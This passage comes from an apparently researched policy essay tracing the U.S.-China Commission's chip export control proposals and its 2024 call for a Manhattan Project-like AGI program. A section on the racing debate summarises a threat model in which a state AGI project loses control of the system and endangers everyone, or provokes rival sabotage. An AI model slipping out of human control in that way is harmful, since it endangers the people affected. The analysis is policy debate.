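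The second recommendation would have widened CFIUS's powers. When a foreign investor takes a stake without gaining control, CFIUS can review the deal only if the American company works with critical technology, certain infrastructure or Americans' personal data. It defines critical technology largely by existing export controls, so a technology that BIS has not yet controlled can fall outside both export controls and CFIUS review. The Commission wanted CFIUS to review investments in any field that China's industrial plans favor, in companies with certain federal funding, and in companies with valuable expertise or production methods. Emily Kilcrease had testified that CFIUS was already struggling to use its existing powers, and the recommendation did not ask for more staff.

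The third was a "risk matrix" for judging the security threat from imported Chinese electronics, with tariffs among the possible responses. It addressed goods coming into the United States, which export controls do not cover. The section argues for it only briefly, mainly by warning that dependence on Chinese components gives Beijing a means of coercion. The government has since acted on at least one such product. In January 2025 BIS banned certain sales and imports of internet-connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian hardware or software. The Commission had wanted a common method for all electronics rather than a rule for one industry.

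The last request was the most useful, because nobody had measured whether the chip controls worked. The Commission wanted GAO to evaluate them within 180 days and update its evaluation every year. The evaluation would cover how far allies and companies cooperated, how China evaded the rules and whether it was developing replacements.

Congress received a GAO report on the export controls, but it did not include that evaluation. Senators Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney had asked GAO to study whether the rules were effective, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published on December 2, 2024, describes how BIS wrote the rules and how companies complied, and lists a 2023 Commission report among its sources. GAO wrote that it "did not assess effectiveness of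 the rules in achieving their objectives".

Members of Congress were still asking for an evaluation of the export controls in 2026. The U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) calls for "rigorous, data-driven evaluation" and would assign it to the State Department's intelligence bureau. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

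### How the controls changed after the report

BIS revised the chip rules on October 17, 2023, eleven days after the Commission closed its research. Under the 2022 rules, whether a chip needed a license depended partly on its interconnect speed, which is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. BIS and an industry association told GAO that companies had designed new chips to fall just below the limits. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the revision replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also required sellers to notify BIS before exporting some chips just under the new threshold.

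On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and added more chipmaking equipment to its control list (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). It also added 140 companies to the Entity List that day, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). That study covers the gaps that remained between U.S. export control law and the laws of allies such as Japan and the Netherlands.

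The Trump administration then loosened one control and tightened another. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Among other conditions, the rule requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). It also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of those to American customers and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users.

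The tightening came in November 2026 and concerned rented computing. BIS already required a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, a point it repeated in guidance that May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule, in force since November 19, requires a license for supplying the chips rather than for renting them out. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

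The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule applies to large-scale AI work rather than small rentals. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

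The rule closed the iFlytek gap more than three and a half years after the newspaper report the Commission cited. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese customers and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before amid scrutiny of ties to a former Megaspeed leader, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

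The weaknesses of 2023 mostly remain. In FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), an advocacy briefing from April, speakers complained of shell companies, too little technical capacity at BIS, and foreign suppliers who fill orders that American firms must refuse. Pending Senate bills would have the Commerce Department track AI chips and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

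### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own versions of products it can no longer buy. Beijing planned its trillion-yuan chip program as the October 2022 rules took effect. Companies told GAO that foreign manufacturers were replacing American parts with alternatives the controls did not cover, which could leave American firms with less money for research. If these shifts go far enough, the United States would lose both sales and leverage.

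One reply to the critics is that China chose self-reliance long before the controls. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that China issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014. In 2018, Chinese state media listed 35 technologies for which the country depended dangerously on foreigners, seven of them related to chips. SMIC's 7-nanometer processor is also poor evidence for the critics. It was made with the help of foreign equipment, which suggests that the controls had gaps more than that they spurred Chinese toolmakers.

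This reply is more convincing about the government's intentions than about the market. While Nvidia and AMD could sell freely in China, they dominated its GPU market, and Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior local chips. The controls gave Chinese chip designers customers they had not won through subsidies. That is an argument for selling China some H200s, although every H200 sold also adds to the computing power that the controls are supposed to limit.

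The Chinese chip industry had not closed the gap by late 2026. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes an opportunity for the industry to narrow it, despite heavy pressure from American controls. Demand for rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia also suggests that the gap remains, because Chinese companies would have less reason to rent computing power abroad if they could get enough good chips at home. So far this fits Hull's description of controls as a delay, but nobody has established how long the delay will be.

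In 2023 the Commission discussed chips mainly as something that the PLA got from abroad. It now treats Chinese self-reliance as a major subject in its own right. Chapter 8 of its 2026 report, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's attempt to control the AI "stack", the layers that an AI product depends on. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that China is working on all of them, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns American policymakers against fixating on the factors behind their current lead, which include access to the best chips.

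## From the 2023 report to the 2024 call for an AGI program

In 2023 the Commission wanted Congress to slow China down and to find out whether the chip controls were working. In November 2024 it also wanted Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American project that built the first atomic bombs during World War II. The AGI program was the first of ten key recommendations in that year's report, which made 32 in total. All 12 members of the Commission voted for the report.

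The Commission recommended two steps to Congress. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for work with leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Most agencies depend on annual appropriations, so the authority would let the government promise companies several years of work, long enough to justify building large data centers.

The other step was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority ratings for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated or unrated ones. An AI developer waiting for chips or electrical equipment could therefore move ahead of commercial customers and most other military programs.

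The recommendation set no budget, deadline or lead agency, and it did not mention keeping the resulting system under control. It also set two different standards for AGI, which would be "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet only the first standard, so Congress could not easily have told when the program had succeeded.

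### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics soon objected that the Commission had not shown this, and they were right about the text. The supporting chapter, the Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), discusses AI for more than 20 pages, but AGI appears only in the recommendation.

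The chapter does contain good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI generally. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. State-led investment in semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, by one estimate, before a national chip fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. Government departments planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. China was also keeping or attracting more talent. Its share of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent.

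None of these facts shows that China had a program to build AGI. Faster chips and more data centers would help such a program, but they would also help with factory automation, surveillance and commercial software. The chapter's main example of how China wanted to use AI was the "AI+" initiative, which aims to modernize traditional industries. The chapter also mentions "Project 596", which produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, but only as an example of the country's history of state-led technology programs.

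The Commission also judged that the United States was ahead in most of what AI requires. It cited a think tank's estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 percent of the world cloud market, compared with about 8 percent for the three largest Chinese providers. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI. By June, some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by some measures, though OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than a year earlier. The Commission added that censorship could hold Chinese developers back, because they had to test each model on at least 20,000 questions to check that its answers were politically safe.

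A large American lead weakens the case for wartime urgency, though a race is still possible. Critics also found technical mistakes in the chapter. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5), and it calls OpenAI "a closed model" when OpenAI is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of language models checked the text behind the Commission's most ambitious request, but they do not affect the figures on chips or cloud computing.

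### What carried over from 2023

The two reports share three premises that could support a national AI program. The first is that China wants to overtake the United States. In 2023 the commissioners described China as a "fast follower" trying to become a leader in weapons, and in 2024 they wrote that Xi was backing technologies that could make China dominant by "leapfrogging" the United States.

The second is that a technological lead can decide who holds power. In 2023 the idea was mainly about war, as in the "technological surprise" that Elsa Kania described. By 2024 the commissioners had extended it to the economy and world politics. They wrote that the country leading in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, would tip the balance of power in its favor.

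The third is that export controls only delay China. In 2024 the Commission wrote that the controls had limited Chinese access to advanced chips but had also spurred China's own chip industry to develop faster. If the controls only delay China, the United States has to use the time it gains, and a large AI program is one way it could do that.

This is a reasonable argument, but the commissioners did not make it in 2023. None of their four technology recommendations that year would have funded AI development. They could just as well have used the same premises to argue for more inspectors or a stronger agreement with allies.

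AI is also much more prominent in the 2024 report. None of the 2023 recommendations mentions it, and the 2023 report has only one paragraph on language models. The first recommendation in 2024 was to pursue a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task. The Washington Times (2024) opened its story with this new "Manhattan Project", whereas the law firms and journalists who covered the 2023 report did not lead with AI.

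The Commission kept its older methods when it called for an AGI program. In 2024 it also asked Congress for more experts at BIS, an office to control American investment in China, and a task force to assess whether export controls worked. With the task force, the Commission returned to a 2023 request that had not been met. It also proposed public spending on technology beyond the AGI program, asking for federal investment in biotechnology and quantum technology "at every level", from basic research to the market. State-backed development was a theme of the 2024 report that the 2023 technology recommendations had lacked.

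The 2024 discussion of AI cites the 2023 report as a reason not to overestimate China, rather than as support for a race. The commissioners noted that China had published more AI research papers than the United States (575,258 against 359,415), then referred readers to their 2023 work on why the number of papers is a poor measure of progress.

### The hearing, the new members and the AGI debate

The Commission returned to AI less than three months after releasing the 2023 report, with a hearing on February 1, 2024, co-chaired by Helberg and Michael Wessel. The agenda, in the Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes a panel on "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". The Commission was already using the language of a race, but it meant a military one, much as in 2023.

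The advice on AI also resembled what the Commission had heard the year before. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security called for "bold action to constrain China's progress" that was narrow enough to avoid "self-defeating steps", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Panelists Call for Tighter Chip Controls, Caution Around Quantum* (2024). Ngor Luong of CSET covered Chinese AI investment. CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which summarizes the testimony, makes three recommendations. The first is that policymakers need "accurate, evidence-based assessments" of China's technological power, and the other two concern restricting and tracking investment in Chinese AI. This testimony helps explain the chapter's material on Chinese funding, but not why the Commission wanted an American AGI program.

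The change in membership explains more. Carolyn Bartholomew and Alex Wong, who led the Commission in 2023, are not among the seven commissioners in the February transcript. Those seven, including Helberg, were all still serving in November. *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), published by the Commission, shows that Leland Miller, Carte Goodwin and Cliff Sims had joined them by May. The November list adds Michael Kuiken and Jonathan Stivers, so five of the 12 people who voted for the AGI program had arrived after the February hearing.

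Kuiken had been national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer while Schumer was majority leader. In a February 2025 interview in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he described how he argued for the program with his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table." This is the clearest evidence of where the recommendation came from, and it points to someone who was not on the Commission two and a half months after the 2023 report. Helberg served in both years and became a prominent public advocate of the program, but his support does not show that he, or the 2023 report, was the source of the idea.

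By then other people in Washington and the AI industry were talking about AGI as a near-term matter of national security. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay which called AGI plausible by 2027 and predicted that the U.S. government would end up running a project to build its successor. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027".

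These works make the Commission's proposal less surprising, but there is no record that the commissioners relied on either. The week before the Commission's report came out, OpenAI released a blueprint for American AI strategy that called for more government funding. The report was current only to October 11, so the blueprint came too late to have shaped it, unless its ideas had reached the commissioners earlier.

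The 2023 report therefore contributed to the call for an AGI program only by expressing fears that made such a program easier to justify a year later. The documented steps toward the program all came after the report, and the most important was a new member's proposal.

### The argument over racing

Kuiken argued that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He noted that the government had carried out the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program through contracts with industry, and he expected it to do the same with AI companies, though the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Helberg told Reuters that, historically, countries that exploit rapid technological change first "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". Phib, an online commenter who quoted the remark, agreed that the government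 should pursue AGI once it looked possible but doubted that China was pursuing it.

Kuiken also answered the charge of thin evidence by arguing that waiting for evidence would be a mistake. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. His view gained some support in January 2025, two months after the report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model much closer to the leading American models than many people in Washington had expected. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the new administration considered tighter export controls.

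DeepSeek's success was evidence of Chinese engineers' ability, but only weak evidence of what the Chinese government was trying to build. The argument from surprise is also too broad, since it would justify a crash program in any technology that China might be developing in secret. It is a better argument for spending more on intelligence about Chinese AI, which would be useful whether or not China was racing to build AGI.

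The most serious objection is that an American program could provoke the danger it was meant to prevent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They accepted that advanced AI could be decisive, but argued that China could see this too. Such a large project would be hard to hide, and if the United States seemed close to building AI far beyond human ability, Chinese leaders would have to fear that Washington would either use it to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either fear would give them a reason to hack or sabotage the project, or even attack its data centers, before it succeeded.

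The paper predicted that such threats would deter each country from a bid for dominance, because its rivals could wreck the attempt. Instead of an open race, it recommended relying on this deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making more chips at home.

Supporters of the program had not answered this objection directly. A month before that paper came out, Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and added, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That preference is a good reason to care who gets AGI first, but it doesn't help if the winner can't control the technology, and it leaves open what China might do before anyone wins. Schriver said he was more worried about the United States being "complacent and asleep at the switch" than about a lack of regulation.

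Much of the disagreement is about what China would do if the United States held back. American restraint would gain little if China is already racing in secret, but if it isn't, a public American crash program could persuade it to start. The Commission's own chapter gives some reason to think the question was still open. It records that China agreed with 27 other governments and the EU on a common approach to AI risks at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and held talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024. It also notes that Beijing avoided firm commitments on military AI.

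Later evidence mostly goes against Helberg's claim about the Chinese state. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to make practical use of AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing along "other axes of progress", partly because of limits on what their industry can do and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do say they want to build AGI, but their ambitions are not a national program like the one the Commission proposed in response.

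### What came of the recommendation

There is no sign that Congress has created or funded the program. In February 2025 Axios reported that lawmakers were occupied with the budget and that the Commission was still presenting its report to them and to administration officials. The closest measure Congress has passed is a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 that requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee is to study how the technology is developing and how the military should respond, which is far less than the race to acquire AGI that the Commission proposed.

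The executive branch came closer on November 24, 2025, when President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data on a single platform. Researchers and companies would use it to train scientific AI models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

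Like the Commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission is a national AI effort that depends on private companies and has security aims. But it aims to speed up scientific discovery in fields such as energy and materials, and the order does not make AGI the goal. The Commission also wanted Congress to provide money and new contracting authority, which a president cannot do by executive order. The order gives AI suppliers no DX rating and does not credit the Commission. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project were common by then, so the fact that both used one is weak evidence that the Commission influenced the order.

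The Commission no longer put AGI first in 2025. The public text of its ten key recommendations for that year, listed on its *Recommendations* page, does not call for an AGI program. One of the ten is classified and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it may include such a call.

The 2025 list also describes a race with China, this time in quantum computing. The commissioners wanted a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with funding for research, laboratories and a new software institute. For this recommendation, they wrote, they presumed that China was "actively racing" to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had reasoned the same way about AGI, but this time the commissioners said openly that they were making a presumption. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat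 China* (2025) put the quantum plan in its headline, as The Washington Times had led with AGI the year before.

The Commission's 2025 recommendations on AI returned to controlling chips. It proposed moving from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use exportable chips above a set performance level only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. The government could then cut off a customer who misused the chips, which it can't do once the hardware is in China. The Commission also wanted BIS to require tracking technology for controlled chips and to replace its presumption of denial for certain licenses with a policy of denial.

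By 2026 Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI program to Axios, were the Commission's chair and vice chair. The Commission had shifted its attention to data and the use of AI in industry. Its March staff paper, *Two Loops* (2026), repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary but mainly argues that Chinese companies can run open models with less computing power, and that using them across the country's manufacturing base produces data for further improvements. Controls on the chips used for training might therefore succeed and still not prevent a Chinese advantage. In August Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which cited a Reuters story.

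Radio Free Asia's account of the November 2026 report does not list an AGI program among the AI proposals either. The commissioners want security evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, time-limited authorizations for using them in sensitive settings, and clearer disclosure of where a model comes from. They also propose an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages its data.

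One proposal does resemble the 2024 recommendation. It would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity, memory or chip packaging that the United States needs. The DX rating would have given American AI projects priority for scarce parts, and the certification would keep Chinese buyers from getting those parts first.
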